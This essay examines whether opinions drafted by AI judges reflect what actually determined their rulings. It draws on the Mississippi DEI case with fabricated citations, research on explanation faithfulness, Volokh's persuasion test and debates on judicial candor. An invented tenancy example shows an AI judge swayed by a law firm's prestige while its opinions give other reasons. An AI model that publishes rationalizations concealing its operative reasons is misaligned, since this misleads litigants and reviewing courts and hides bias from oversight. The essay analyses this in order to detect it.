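# Whether an AI judge's written reasons reflect what actually determined its ruling

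## What an AI judge's reasons are, and when they count as the real ones

An AI judge is an AI system that decides a legal dispute or drafts the decision. (Machine-learning papers also use "judge" for a model that grades other models' outputs.) It produces a ruling, which is the outcome of the case, such as affirm or reverse, and an opinion, which is the published text that gives reasons for the ruling. Losing parties read the opinion to learn why they lost, appeal courts check it for errors, and later courts look in it for the rule the case established. All of them assume some connection between the reasons and the outcome. When a language model, a program that generates text piece by piece, writes the opinion, even a well-argued one may have little to do with what produced the ruling. Lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how much that should matter.

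A recent Mississippi case raised the question even though a human judge made the ruling. In July 2025 the federal district judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and colleges. His order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, quoted four phrases from the statute that it does not contain, and cited declarations from four people absent from the record, according to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*. Wingate said that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which reached the docket by mistake. The corrected version still cited a case that does not exist. On October 22, 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, vacated the longer-lasting injunction that followed and ordered a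 new judge for the case, without deciding whether the law is constitutional.

Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one of the appeals judges asked at oral argument whether the panel could confidently find that the made-up citations did not sway the decision. Either the ruling rested partly on fiction, or it rested on something else and the order gave a false picture of why the judge ruled as he did. Judge Jerry Smith's opinion for the panel leaned toward the second reading. Smith wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent," had ignored and manipulated the governing law "apparently to satisfy a policy agenda" (quoted in Arrington (2026), *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). He inferred this from visible faults in the order. An order with real parties and real citations would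 have given the panel much less to go on, whatever the motive behind it. Anyone can catch a fake citation by looking it up, but looking up a real one doesn't show whether it played any part in the decision.

Nobody knows exactly how common AI drafting is, since most of it happens in chambers. Avery (2026), in *Introducing the "Hard" Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, writes that judges now openly acknowledge using AI to draft opinions. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 US federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), and 112 answered. Over 60% of those had used an AI tool in their judicial work, most commonly for legal research, and 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Judges with strong feelings about AI may have been more or less likely to reply. The National Center for State Courts, in a framework reproduced in R Street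 Institute's *Due Processing*, rates drafting opinions as moderate risk and rules out automated decisions about incarceration. Arbitration has gone further. The American Arbitration Association has opened an AI arbitrator to two-party construction disputes argued on paper (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The AI drafts a recommended award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if needed and issues, according to the association's fact sheet (2025). A Canadian decision has set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI, according to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*. In February 2026, a Fifth Circuit panel remarked on a district judge who had told the *Wall Street Journal* about using AI in an election-law case, possibly the one under appeal. The panel quoted a senator's view that AI "must not be a substitute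 for legal judgment", in a passage reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI*. By December 2026, the law professor Lawrence Lessig was writing about "the rise of AI written judicial opinions" in *Against AI-Shaming v2*.

### How a language model writes a ruling and an opinion

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It performs a long series of numerical operations on all the text so far (the instructions, the briefs, the record and anything it has already produced) to calculate a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A 3,000-word opinion takes roughly 4,000 rounds.

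The software picks the token for its ruling, such as "affirmed", the same way it picks "the". Suppose that, at the point where the ruling is due, "affirmed" has a probability of 0.7 and "reversed" has a probability of 0.3. Submitting the same appeal ten times would then produce about seven affirmances and three reversals, unless the operator has set the software always to pick the most likely token. This randomness matters when anyone tries to find out what a particular ruling depended on.

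People use the word "reasoning" for the internal computation, the reasoning trace and the opinion. The internal computation is the arithmetic inside each round. It produces the ruling, but nobody can simply read it as a list of legal considerations. The reasoning trace, also called chain of thought, is step-by-step text that many models write before their answer. A court or vendor may keep it, hide it or delete it. The opinion is the text that the parties receive. The trace and the opinion are both output, but their content can differ. For example, a tenant's earlier complaints might take up much of the trace and not appear in the opinion. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats free-text explanations and chains of thought as separate forms of explanation with different weaknesses, and describes explanations in general as simplified, possibly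 imprecise approximations of what happens inside the model.

A model computes each token from the text before it, so the order of the verdict and the reasons limits which can have influenced the other. If the model writes "reversed" before its opinion, nothing in the opinion can have influenced that word. The opinion may still be accurate, since the considerations it gives may be the same ones that led the model to write "reversed". It may also be a post-hoc rationalization, meaning reasons composed to support an answer already reached on other grounds. Because the model computes the opinion from text that includes "reversed", it will probably argue for reversal whatever led it to choose that word.

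When an AI judge writes its reasons first, it computes the ruling from text that includes them, so they can affect the ruling, but they might not. The probability of reversal may already have been 95 percent before the first sentence of reasoning, with every later sentence leading toward that result. A court rule requiring AI judges to give their reasons before ruling would therefore make it possible for the reasons to affect the ruling, but wouldn't show that they did.

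### Plausible, faithful, operative

The standard terms for this problem come from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. It can be either one without the other. In one of the paper's examples, a separate component learns to explain a model's decisions from explanations that people have supplied. It learns what a good explanation looks like, but nothing in the set-up ensures that its text reflects how the model decided. A language model trained on many human judicial opinions is in a similar position, except that it also produces the ruling.

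Jacovi and Goldberg use a courtroom example to show the danger of confusing a plausible explanation with a faithful one. A judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge relies on it in a decision with legal consequences, whereas an implausible one would at least have made the judge wary.

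They also argue that human readers cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They add that an explanation can help people without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because highlighted words go with right answers, yet the highlights would bear no relation to how the system worked. Similarly, a panel of experienced appellate lawyers can tell whether an opinion is well argued, which is what the law professor Eugene Volokh's proposed persuasion test would ask of them, but the quality of the argument does not show whether it influenced the ruling.

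Any summary of a computation loses information, so no explanation short of the full computation will be perfectly faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and propose assessing how faithful explanations are on particular tasks and kinds of input. For example, an AI judge's opinions might reflect its actual grounds well in contract cases but poorly in sentencing.

Researchers need an observable way to test whether an explanation reflects what determined a decision. In one family of tests that Jacovi and Goldberg describe, researchers remove the parts of the input that the explanation marks as most important and check whether the decision changes. Removing the parts marked as least important should not change it. Applied to law, the same idea defines an operative reason as a consideration that affected the ruling, so that changing it could have changed the outcome.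 The counterfactual test looks for operative reasons by changing one feature of a case, holding the rest fixed, and checking whether the ruling changes. A faithful opinion accurately reports the operative reasons.

The definition has a known weakness when either of two reasons would have been enough for the ruling. Suppose a tenant's notice was both late and sent to the wrong address, and either defect alone would have defeated the claim. If the tester corrects only one defect, the tenant still loses, so testing them one at a time makes it look as though neither mattered. The tester has to correct both at once, or check whether correcting one changes the probability of the ruling even when the ruling itself stays the same.

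Legal philosophers drew a similar distinction long before language models existed. In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), Richard Wasserstrom separated how a judge reaches a decision from how the judge justifies it. The American legal realists had argued that judges often begin with a hunch and look for the law afterwards. For Wasserstrom, even if this is how judges reach decisions, it leaves open whether those decisions are justified, much as a proof's validity doesn't depend on what prompted the mathematician to try it. Faithfulness concerns how the decision came about, so an opinion can misreport that and still justify the decision.

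A sound justification is more reassuring when the law tightly constrains the case. If only one ruling can be justified, a sound justification leaves little room for hidden influences to do harm. But in many closer disputes, a competent lawyer could write a respectable opinion for either side, so the justification cannot explain why the judge chose one over the other.

### An invented example: the landlord's law firm

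In a hypothetical test, an AI judge decides each of 100 close tenancy disputes twice. The two files for each dispute are identical except that the landlord's lawyers come from a famous firm in one and an unknown firm in the other. The firm's prestige is a cue, a feature of the input that should not affect the answer but may.

| Outcome of the two runs | Disputes |
|---|---|
| Landlord wins both times | 44 |
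| Landlord wins only with the famous firm | 14 |
| Landlord wins only with the unknown firm | 2 |
| Tenant wins both times | 40 |

The landlord wins 58 disputes with the famous firm and 46 without it, and 16 rulings change depending on whether the firm is involved. The AI judge never cites the firm's standing as a reason in its 200 opinions.

Some rulings could flip by chance, but if prestige made no difference, each of the 16 flips would be as likely to favor the famous firm as to go against it. A split at least as lopsided as 14 to 2 would then occur about four times in a thousand. So prestige almost certainly affected rulings in this set, and the opinions, taken together, omit it. A careful tester would rotate several firm names, in case one of them carried some other association. This effect can be found by comparing rulings, without looking inside the model, but not by reading the opinions.

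There is some evidence that inspecting explanations is a poor substitute for testing outcomes. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) retrained a model that predicts which articles of the European Convention on Human Rights a case involves. The retraining was meant to weaken social stereotypes. Differences in the model's predictions across demographic groups did not shrink, while a standard measure of how well its explanations matched its predictions got worse. They conclude from this that auditors must measure fairness directly. The model classifies documents but doesn't write opinions, so the result applies to AI judges by analogy at best.

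In one of the 14 disputes, a tenant had sent a text message about a broken boiler, and the lease required written notice. With the famous firm on the file, the opinion holds that the message did not meet that requirement. With the unknown firm, it holds that the message was notice enough. Both opinions read well. The change of firm may explain the different rulings, but the AI judge might have ruled both ways even with the same firm. If the tester runs the 100 files twice more with nothing changed, and four rulings flip, two in each direction, then perhaps two of the 14 flips were also luck, and the opinions don't show which two.

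More runs help up to a point. Suppose the landlord in the boiler dispute wins 90 runs out of 100 with the famous firm and 60 out of 100 with the unknown one. Prestige clearly matters in this dispute. But the parties got a single ruling, and a landlord who won with the famous firm might well have won without it, since roughly 60 of those 90 wins would have happened anyway. Prestige may also have mattered in the 84 disputes that did not flip. With the same odds, the landlord would win both runs in a single pair 54% of the time (0.9 × 0.6), so the test would show no flip even though the firm mattered a good deal.

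The stated reason may also have affected the ruling. If the notice had been a signed letter instead of a text message, the tenant might have won even against the famous firm. The opinion would then be correct about the notice but omit the firm's influence, which is a different fault from making up a reason that had no effect. The law-firm test can't distinguish these faults because it changes only the firm, so someone would have to vary the notice too. Even then, the tests could show the court running the system how biased its rulings are overall, but a tenant who lost to the famous firm still wouldn't know whether she would have won against the other one.

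## The view that a persuasive opinion is enough

The tenant who lost to the famous law firm has an opinion that gives reasons for her defeat, but she can't find out whether the firm's name decided her case. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that this kind of gap is no reason to refuse an AI judge. He would accept one whose opinions reliably convince expert readers that its rulings are right, even if the opinions don't describe how it reached those rulings. He offered this as a thought experiment, when AI legal analysis was "in its infancy" and he thought a program might never write a persuasive brief. Programs can now do that kind of work. Ehrlich (2026), in *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, tells fellow trial lawyers that generative AI can quickly and competently read the briefs in an appeal, analyze the issues and draft an opinion.

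### Judging by results

Volokh starts from the idea that a machine's fitness for a job depends on what it produces, not how it produces it. A program that reliably diagnoses illness is a good diagnostician, whether or not its workings resemble a doctor's thinking. In the same way, a system that reliably produces sound opinions is fit to judge. The system would have to explain its rulings. People sometimes trust a human judge's unexplained order because they trust the judge's character or oath, but AI judges have neither, so "their written justifications are all that can make us accept their decisions."

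Volokh argues that an AI judge only has to match the people it would replace. He names his persuasion test after John Henry, the American folk hero who hammered through rock faster than a steam drill. The railroad couldn't hire a team of John Henrys, so a drill that beat the average worker was good enough. In the test, ten average human judges and the AI might each write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of ten experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The AI passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average human contestant's. The choice of human contestants depends on the job, so an AI candidate for a supreme court would have to match experienced appellate judges.

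Although people want correct results from a court, Volokh focuses on persuasion because lawyers disagree about what is correct, and the same lawyer may find several positions defensible. Any reader, however, can say whether an opinion convinced her. Lawyers often call an argument persuasive while thinking it wrong, but Volokh counts an opinion as persuasive only if it actually convinces the reader. A panel member who is convinced has concluded that the ruling is legally correct, and it would be odd for her to add that its author is bad at judging. Volokh doesn't worry much about rhetorical tricks, since retired judges have spent decades resisting them.

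Volokh limits this criterion to questions of law and the application of law to facts. To test whether an AI can tell which witness is lying, he would use recorded testimony from cases where the organizers know the truth, and count right answers. He relies on persuasion only when there are no known answers to check against. That weakens the comparison with medicine, because a wrong diagnosis can be discovered no matter how many doctors it convinced. He concedes a similar problem with opinions that predict how a new legal rule will work, where an AI judge may win only because the panel shares its bad forecasts. He still prefers the test to relying on credentials and reputations, as we do when we choose human judges.

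An AI that passes would first draft opinions for a human judge. If the judge almost never had to change them, the court could promote the AI to judge, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner and stops reviewing each brief. Volokh calls this a switch from retail to wholesale evaluation. He expects large gains from it: faster and cheaper courts, open to people who cannot afford lawyers, with judges that have no friends to favor or elections to win. After the switch, nobody would need to check individual rulings, so a great deal depends on what the test can detect.

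### Judge Hal and Judge Robby

Ian Kerr and Carissima Mathen objected that judging requires following rules, and that a machine cannot truly follow rules if it has no commitment to them and no part in the social life around them. Volokh replies with two imaginary machines. Judge Hal's programmers have given it the rules of law and instructions for applying them and reconciling them when they conflict. Judge Robby might generate millions of possible opinions and screen them with an algorithm that compares each with the binding precedents. Volokh chose this second method because it is so far from rule-following as lawyers understand it, and he doesn't claim that it would work well.

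Suppose Robby's opinions persuade the panel more often than Hal's. The panel has then found them more consistent with the law, and Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal merely because Hal "follows rules". Hal could win only by writing better opinions.

This view is hard to fault if Robby's opinions are better across the board, as the example assumes. But an actual panel would know only how Robby did in the cases the panel read. If Hal works as described, its rules give some assurance about disputes unlike any in the test, and more than Robby's record does. So even someone who cares only about output has a reason to ask about method, because it is evidence of future output. Volokh could answer that a court should test Robby on more cases, including more unusual ones.

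### Supporting reasons in place of true ones

In a section headed "Sincerity", Volokh asks an AI judge to give reasons that support its result. He says he has carefully avoided asking it to explain why it reached that result, and he acknowledges in a footnote that the reasons it gives might not match the program's actual internal reasons.

He first argues that it's unclear what the machine's own reasons would be. A program that worked through a series of if-then tests could report which conditions the case satisfied, and one that weighed factors could report the weights. But a neural network, the kind of system behind today's language models, might have nothing to report except mathematical transformations of numbers drawn indirectly from the documents, and that account, though true, "might mean nothing to us."

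Volokh also thinks human judges are in much the same position. In his view, they often can't say with confidence why they believed a witness or exercised discretion as they did, and they react first and then offer explanations they hope will persuade. He concludes that programmers should build the AI judge to choose the result with the most persuasive explanation and then give that explanation, "not to write a true account of why the result was reached."

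The first ground is incomplete because there are other true accounts of a ruling besides a full record of the arithmetic, which would indeed be useless to a tenant. Someone who reruns the tenancy files with the law firms swapped can report that the firm's prestige affected the outcomes. That is a true statement about operative reasons, and the tenant would understand it.

Volokh does care about sincerity in human judges. He would condemn a judge who admitted to choosing a result to please voters and win reelection, because we want judges to act on their real views. An AI judge, he says, has no real views and no career to advance, so it can be neither sincere nor insincere. Even if an AI judge therefore has no bad motives, its opinion can still misreport the reasons that determined the ruling, and people who rely on that opinion can be harmed as a result.

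### The design as a procedure

Volokh sketches a machine that would do what he asks. He introduces it as an assistant that recommends rulings to a human judge, and later promotes the same technology to the bench. It would work like this:

1. List the results open to the court, such as affirming or reversing.
2. For each result, write the most persuasive opinion possible.
3. Score each opinion by how likely it is to persuade the intended readers.
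4. Choose the result whose opinion has the highest score, and issue that opinion.

He also gives a formula. Let *R* be the set of possible results, *M(r)* the most persuasive opinion for result *r*, and *P(o)* the persuasiveness of opinion *o* to a particular group of readers. The machine chooses a result *a* in *R* such that no other result *b* in *R* has *P(M(b))* > *P(M(a))*. If two results tie for the top score, both satisfy the formula, so something other than persuasiveness has to break the tie.

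In this machine, persuasiveness is the operative reason. If the losing opinion's score rose far enough, the ruling would flip, even with the lease, the text message and the statute unchanged. The legal considerations matter only through their effect on the scores. If the tenant had sent a signed letter, the best opinion for the landlord would presumably have scored much lower, and the tenant would have won. So the reasons in the published opinion can also be operative, but only indirectly, and anything else that raises a score, such as a confident tone or a sympathetic detail, affects the ruling in the same way. A faithful opinion would have to say that the landlord won because the best opinion for him outscored the best opinion for the tenant, but the machine would never publish that explanation because it would persuade nobody.

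An AI judge that picks the result it can best defend to expert readers awkwardly resembles a judge who wants to please the voters, since both choose a result for its effect on an audience. But Volokh can point out that the audiences differ, because voters decide whether the judge keeps the job, while expert readers decide whether the ruling is right in law.

A language model that simply writes a ruling and an opinion need not work this way. It produces one opinion, may never compose the best case for the other side, and has no separate step that compares the two. Training on well-argued opinions may make its prose persuasive without making persuasiveness determine the ruling. The ruling could depend on the law, on the firm's name or on both, and the opinion could read equally well in each case. A court that cites Volokh to defend buying such a model has not bought the machine he described,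 which would at least leave both opinions and both scores for an auditor to inspect.

### A close case

In the earlier example, a tenant sent a text about a broken boiler when her lease required written notice. Suppose 80 percent of expert readers would agree that she should win if they saw only the best opinion for her, and 79 percent would agree that the landlord should win if they saw only the best opinion for him. Neither opinion mentions the lawyers, so these figures are the same whichever firm is involved. But the scoring program has learned from past cases to add three points for clients of the famous firm.

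| Landlord's lawyers | Score of best opinion for tenant | Score of best opinion for landlord | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown firm | 80 | 79 | Tenant wins |
| Famous firm | 80 | 82 | Landlord wins |

When the famous firm is on the file, the panel receives the opinion favoring the landlord, and about eight members in ten find it convincing. If the average human judge persuades seven in ten, the AI judge does better than average in this case, and it would have done so with the opposite ruling too. The percentages persuaded by the two opinions add up to 159, so at least 59 percent of readers would have agreed with whichever opinion they received. Both opinions are good and each reader saw only one, so these readers would not be careless to agree.

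The persuasion test can barely detect this kind of fault. Suppose all ten test cases were like the boiler dispute and the firm's name changed the ruling in every one. With ten panel members voting on each case, the AI judge would lose about one favorable vote in a hundred because of the bias. If the votes are independent, chance alone typically moves the number of favorable votes by about four. Even if the panel also read human judges' opinions in the same dispute, some of them for the tenant, and realized that the case was close, nothing in the AI's opinion would show that the firm's name had affected the ruling.

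Before describing the automatic version, Volokh suggests that a human judge could ask for an opinion supporting each possible outcome, read them all and adopt the most persuasive one. This would work better, because the judge would see how close the boiler dispute was. Automating the choice saves the judge time but removes the losing opinion from view.

### Testing for prejudice

Volokh does not discuss a case like this, but he combines the persuasion test with other safeguards. To keep prejudice out, he proposes measures such as programming the AI judge to ignore a party's race and vetting its training data. He also proposes test cases in which the facts stay the same and a witness's demographic attributes change. The program must forget each case before it decides the next. If the results differ, evaluators ask it to explain the difference, and if the explanation doesn't persuade them,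 engineers adjust the program.

This counterfactual test can be extended to law firms, and it would work well on the boiler dispute. The court could remove the firm's name from the file, or run the file under both names and see the ruling change. The machine's reasons might attribute the difference to the text message, but an alert evaluator would reject that explanation because the message is identical in both files.

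The reply also fits Volokh's first principle, because comparing rulings on paired files is still a way of judging output. It fits less well with using persuasiveness as the criterion, because both opinions were persuasive and only comparing the rulings revealed the fault.

Testers can only vary a cue they have thought of, though. Volokh accepts that some biases may be too subtle to notice or too hard to prove. In his example, an AI judge might come to rely on particular words in the briefs that happened to go with winning in past cases. A tester working from a list of protected groups would not think to vary those words. Volokh answers that human judges have hidden biases too, and that nobody can reliably test them by having them decide the same case twice with only the defendant's race changed. In his view, an AI judge only has to be as fair as human judges are.

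But matching the average human judge is a weaker safeguard when one program decides most of the cases. A judge who favors famous firms affects one courtroom, and colleagues with other biases may partly offset the harm, whereas a program with the same bias applies it in every close case it decides. Volokh notes that human prejudices are often widely shared too, but he still thinks the risk of large-scale exploitation is greater with AI judges, because a single program handles so many cases and its errors are less familiar than human ones. If the public could run the program, advocacy groups could check it for bias, but litigants could also try thousands of versions of their argument until they found the wording that wins. Volokh leaves open how much access to allow.

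### When either ruling was defensible

He could also reply that the boiler dispute had no single right answer. If four experts in five can accept a ruling for either side, the tenant cannot show that the court got the law wrong. The court had to rule one way or the other, and it gave her a ruling supported by respectable reasons.

This is a good answer to the charge of legal error, but it gives up part of Volokh's standard. He expressly wanted the panel to be convinced that the ruling was correct, not just that it fell within the range of acceptable outcomes. In a close case, a panel that reads one opinion can be fully convinced that the ruling was correct when it has established only that the ruling was within that range.

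The reply also doesn't address unequal treatment. In 200 disputes exactly like this one, with the famous firm representing the landlord in half of them, coin flips would give landlords about 50 wins in each half. The machine in the table rules for the landlord in all 100 cases with the famous firm and in none of the 100 without it. All 200 opinions are defensible, and about four in five readers would find each one convincing, but tenants would still have good reason to object to the court.

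In *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, Kieffaber imagines a new country whose only judge is a language model, Judge.AI. Citizens can describe what they plan to do and learn in advance exactly how it would rule. Kieffaber's test is whether people can know the law before they act, whereas Volokh asks whether an opinion convinces experts. When a statute has no clear meaning, Kieffaber says, Judge.AI "could flip a coin", provided that it announces the answer beforehand and keeps to it. He claims only that textualists, who hold that judges should apply the words of a statute as written, ought to welcome such a system, and says he never argued that it would be good.

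Advance answers make an arbitrary rule much less harmful. A tenant who learns on Monday that text messages don't count can post a letter on Tuesday, and she has little need to know the reason for the rule. But the answer she gets is reliable only if her question includes everything that will affect the ruling, and she won't think to mention which lawyers her landlord may hire next year. Kieffaber avoids the problem by stipulating that Judge.AI is perfectly neutral. In a real system, a hidden cue would make later rulings differ from advance answers, so his standard could expose some faults that a panel persuaded by the opinion would miss.

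### Keeping a human to decide

Ehrlich defends a more modest arrangement in which AI writes drafts and human judges make the rulings. He thinks AI is well suited to disputes that established rules can settle, and freer than human judges from personal stakes and sympathies. But he says it lacks conscience, by which he means the ability to see that a legally correct result is unacceptable and to look for a lawful way around it. He would therefore have humans decide cases that depend on a clash of values, such as those about abortion or gun rights, and step in when a routine case produces an unjust result.

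Ehrlich takes as his model a state appeals court in Riverside, California, which sends the parties a tentative opinion in every appeal, a month or two before argument. He has heard the justices there discuss "what the tentative says" as though none of them had helped to write it. He infers that a staff attorney probably did most of the drafting, and he sees little difficulty in replacing that draft with an AI draft that is openly acknowledged as such. The court would then ask the lawyers what the analysis got wrong.

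This treats the opinion as a proposal that lawyers can attack, which helps in the boiler dispute. The tenant's lawyer would read the draft ruling for the landlord and argue against it, so the human judges would hear both sides before ruling. The dispute also shows a problem with how Ehrlich sorts cases. He says a skilled analyst can answer some questions correctly from the law and the facts. Whether a text message is written notice looks like one of those questions, yet skilled readers would accept either answer here.

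The lawyer could attack only the reasons in the draft, and the firm's prestige would not be among them. That might not matter much if the judges weighed both arguments afresh, because their own reasons would decide the case. Ehrlich worries that they won't have time, because the overload that will lead courts to use AI drafts also leaves judges and clerks fewer hours to check them.

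## The view that the stated reasons must be the ones that decided the case

Suppose the tenant in the boiler dispute appeals, and the appeal court agrees that a text message counts as written notice and sends the case back. The AI judge still favors the famous firm, so it may well find another respectable ground, such as a month of late rent, and rule for the landlord again. The tenant would lose despite winning on notice, because the ruling never depended on notice alone. People who hold that the stated reasons must be the ones that decided the case think this is unfair to her and bad for the law, even if each opinion reads well.

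### What a losing party can contest

When Ruth Bader Ginsburg was a federal appeals judge, her court offered litigants an immediate decision if they would go without an opinion. *Judicial Sincerity* (Schwartzman, 2008) quotes her 1985 report that no one had accepted in her nearly five years on the court. She explained that parties, especially the losers, want to know why the court ruled as it did.

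Reasons are valuable to the losing party partly because she can challenge them. Krotoszynski (2022), who accuses US judges of using makeweight arguments in constitutional cases, points out that without candor litigants can't know whether to argue the rule a court states or the one it follows. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, raise a similar worry about opaque AI tools that assist judges, and look to legal rights to an explanation to keep those tools open to challenge.

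In *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019), the law professors Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman predict that AI adjudication will tend to make the legal system more incomprehensible and alienating to the public. A readable opinion may not solve this problem. If it leaves out what decided the case, people will be able to follow its argument but will be debating the wrong reasons.

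Hidden discrimination is the most serious version of the problem. An appeal court would quickly reverse a ruling that openly relied on a tenant's race. If race had the same influence but the opinion discussed only the lease's notice clause, the court might find nothing to correct. Better writing makes the discrimination harder to detect, because a reviewer has fewer odd passages to question.

Explanations may also affect whether people appeal at all. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case decided with the help of AI. Some participants learned how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. The press release of November 10, 2026, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, gives these averages on seven-point scales:

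| Measure | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked); 4.33 (how it reached the recommendation) |

The researchers think explanations work largely by making people feel respected, and feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. How people respond when they imagine losing a case is weak evidence of what someone facing eviction would do. Real courts also usually give at least some reasons, so the comparison with no explanation probably overstates the effect.

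The experiment varied the kind of explanation but not its accuracy. Participants could not check what they read, so a false explanation might have reassured them just as much. Someone who thinks a persuasive opinion is enough can welcome these results, since people who accept a ruling can get on with their lives, but those who think the stated reasons must be the ones that decided the case will worry that people could be misled into not bringing appeals they should.

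### Sincerity, candor and faithfulness

Lawyers first debated this question about human judges. David Shapiro made the best-known case for openness in *In Defense of Judicial Candor* (1987). He argued that constitutions, statutes and precedents do little to restrain judges who feel free to believe one thing about the law and write another. In *A Theory of Judicial Candor* (2017), Fallon quotes Shapiro's question about who would be "Grinch-like enough to argue for lack of candor". Fallon answers that almost no one would, though perhaps more people than one might expect, and he thinks defining candor is harder.

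Schwartzman distinguishes sincerity from candor. A judge is sincere if she believes what she writes and means to write it. Candor, in its most demanding sense, also requires her to disclose everything she considers relevant. Suppose a judge sees two grounds for a ruling, each sufficient, but her colleagues accept only the one she likes less. If she writes the opinion on that ground and never mentions the other, she is sincere but not fully candid. Schwartzman thinks she has done her duty, because she has given the parties a reason she believes is sufficient.

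His argument for the duty is that courts back their rulings with force, so the state owes the people it coerces reasons that they could, at least in principle, understand and accept. No judge can be sure that her reasons are good enough, so she has to publish them and let others look for mistakes. If she publishes reasons she doesn't believe, critics will examine those instead of her actual grounds.

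The legal philosopher Martin Golding had objected that sincerity is irrelevant. In a line Schwartzman quotes, he wrote that "The justifiability of the decision depends on how well the decision is reasoned." Golding's view is close to Volokh's. Schwartzman concedes that a judge can give a sound reason without believing it, but he thinks reasons are more likely to be sound if the judge believes them. He adds that insincere reasons keep the real grounds out of public debate.

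The point about belief is weak when the judge is a machine. A program that chooses arguments because they convince retired judges might filter out bad ones as well as a single judge's conviction does. The point about public debate still holds, because it doesn't depend on what the author believes. If prestige is deciding close tenancy cases, public debate about text messages won't fix that.

But sincerity is a weaker requirement than faithfulness. Schwartzman notes that a judge who is wrong about her own beliefs isn't being insincere. A human judge could favor the famous firm without realizing it and write a sincere opinion about notice. Anyone who insists that an AI judge's stated reasons be the ones that decided the case therefore asks more of it than Schwartzman asks of people. The best defense of this double standard is probably practical. Testers can rerun a program to find out what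 determined its ruling, whereas honesty may be the most that anyone can demand of a human judge.

An opinion can also mislead without containing anything false. Schwartzman retells a story about Saint Athanasius, who met his persecutors while rowing on a river. They asked where the traitor Athanasius was, and he replied, "Not far away," and rowed on. An opinion misleads in the same way if it cites a notice defect that did matter but omits the law firm. Schwartzman's narrower definition of candor forbids replies like the saint's, because it forbids a judge to mislead people knowingly. It is hard to say what "knowingly" would mean for a language model, which is one reason to ask about operative reasons instead.

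Critics of candor have mostly worried about how courts work as institutions. Judges who sit together need to compromise, and if each insisted on her own reasons, the court might issue many separate opinions and weaken its precedents. Schwartzman finds little evidence for this, and the worry wouldn't apply to an AI judge sitting alone. Scott Altman's 1990 article *Beyond Candor* makes a stranger objection, that judges with inaccurate beliefs about how they decide might decide better than they would if they saw themselves clearly. For example, a judge who thinks that rules settle her cases may bend the rules less. That benefit comes from the judge's own mistaken belief, so a misleading opinion from an AI judge wouldn't produce it, unless the AI wrote in legal terms before ruling and this changed how it ruled.

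### Whether an AI judge has any reasons to report

Some critics go further than saying that an AI judge may misreport its reasons, and claim that it has none. Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, defends this view by imagining a creature, the syntax monster, that can predict word for word what a human judge would write, using only statistical patterns in other texts. People make it a judge, and it orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. If Tom asks why, the only true answer is that certain patterns of characters go with certain others. This answer doesn't try to show that Tom ought to pay, and Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably leave with a chuckle. He would say the same of a human judge whose only explanation for a harsh sentence was having missed lunch.

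Even a judge who mechanically applies a foolish rule passes Afrouzi's test, because a rule is at least the kind of thing that can justify a decision. He thinks every AI system of the current kind fails it, because they all work by correlation, and better data or more computing power will only make the correlations more accurate. He is willing to assume that an AI's rulings perfectly match a good human judge's, so his argument doesn't depend on finding mistakes.

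He replies to Volokh that supporting reasons are a rationale only if someone decided on the basis of them. Anyone can attach a justification to a ruling afterwards, even one based on the positions of the planets. He presses this point hardest where several outcomes are defensible. There, he argues, an outcome is right partly because it was reached through a proper process, and a well-written opinion can't supply that later. This is a strong answer to the suggestion that the tenant has no complaint because either ruling was defensible. Having a human judge decide every case afresh might repair the defect, but would make the AI redundant.

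The weak point is the premise that correlation leaves no room for reasons. Human thought also depends on neurons firing, which has nothing to do with justice. Afrouzi answers that this comparison mixes up levels. He says neurons correspond to electricity in a circuit, and statistics emerges from that electricity as reasoning emerges from neurons. But one could ask why reasoning about leases couldn't then emerge from the statistics. He says that algorithms reduce to the activity of their circuits while human reasoning doesn't reduce to neurons, and cites a consensus among philosophers, though reductionists about the mind would dispute it. He also describes AI as only predicting what people would say or approve. That description fits older systems better than current language models, which developers train partly by rewarding answers that software can check. Afrouzi also worries about juries,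 which decide serious cases without giving reasons.

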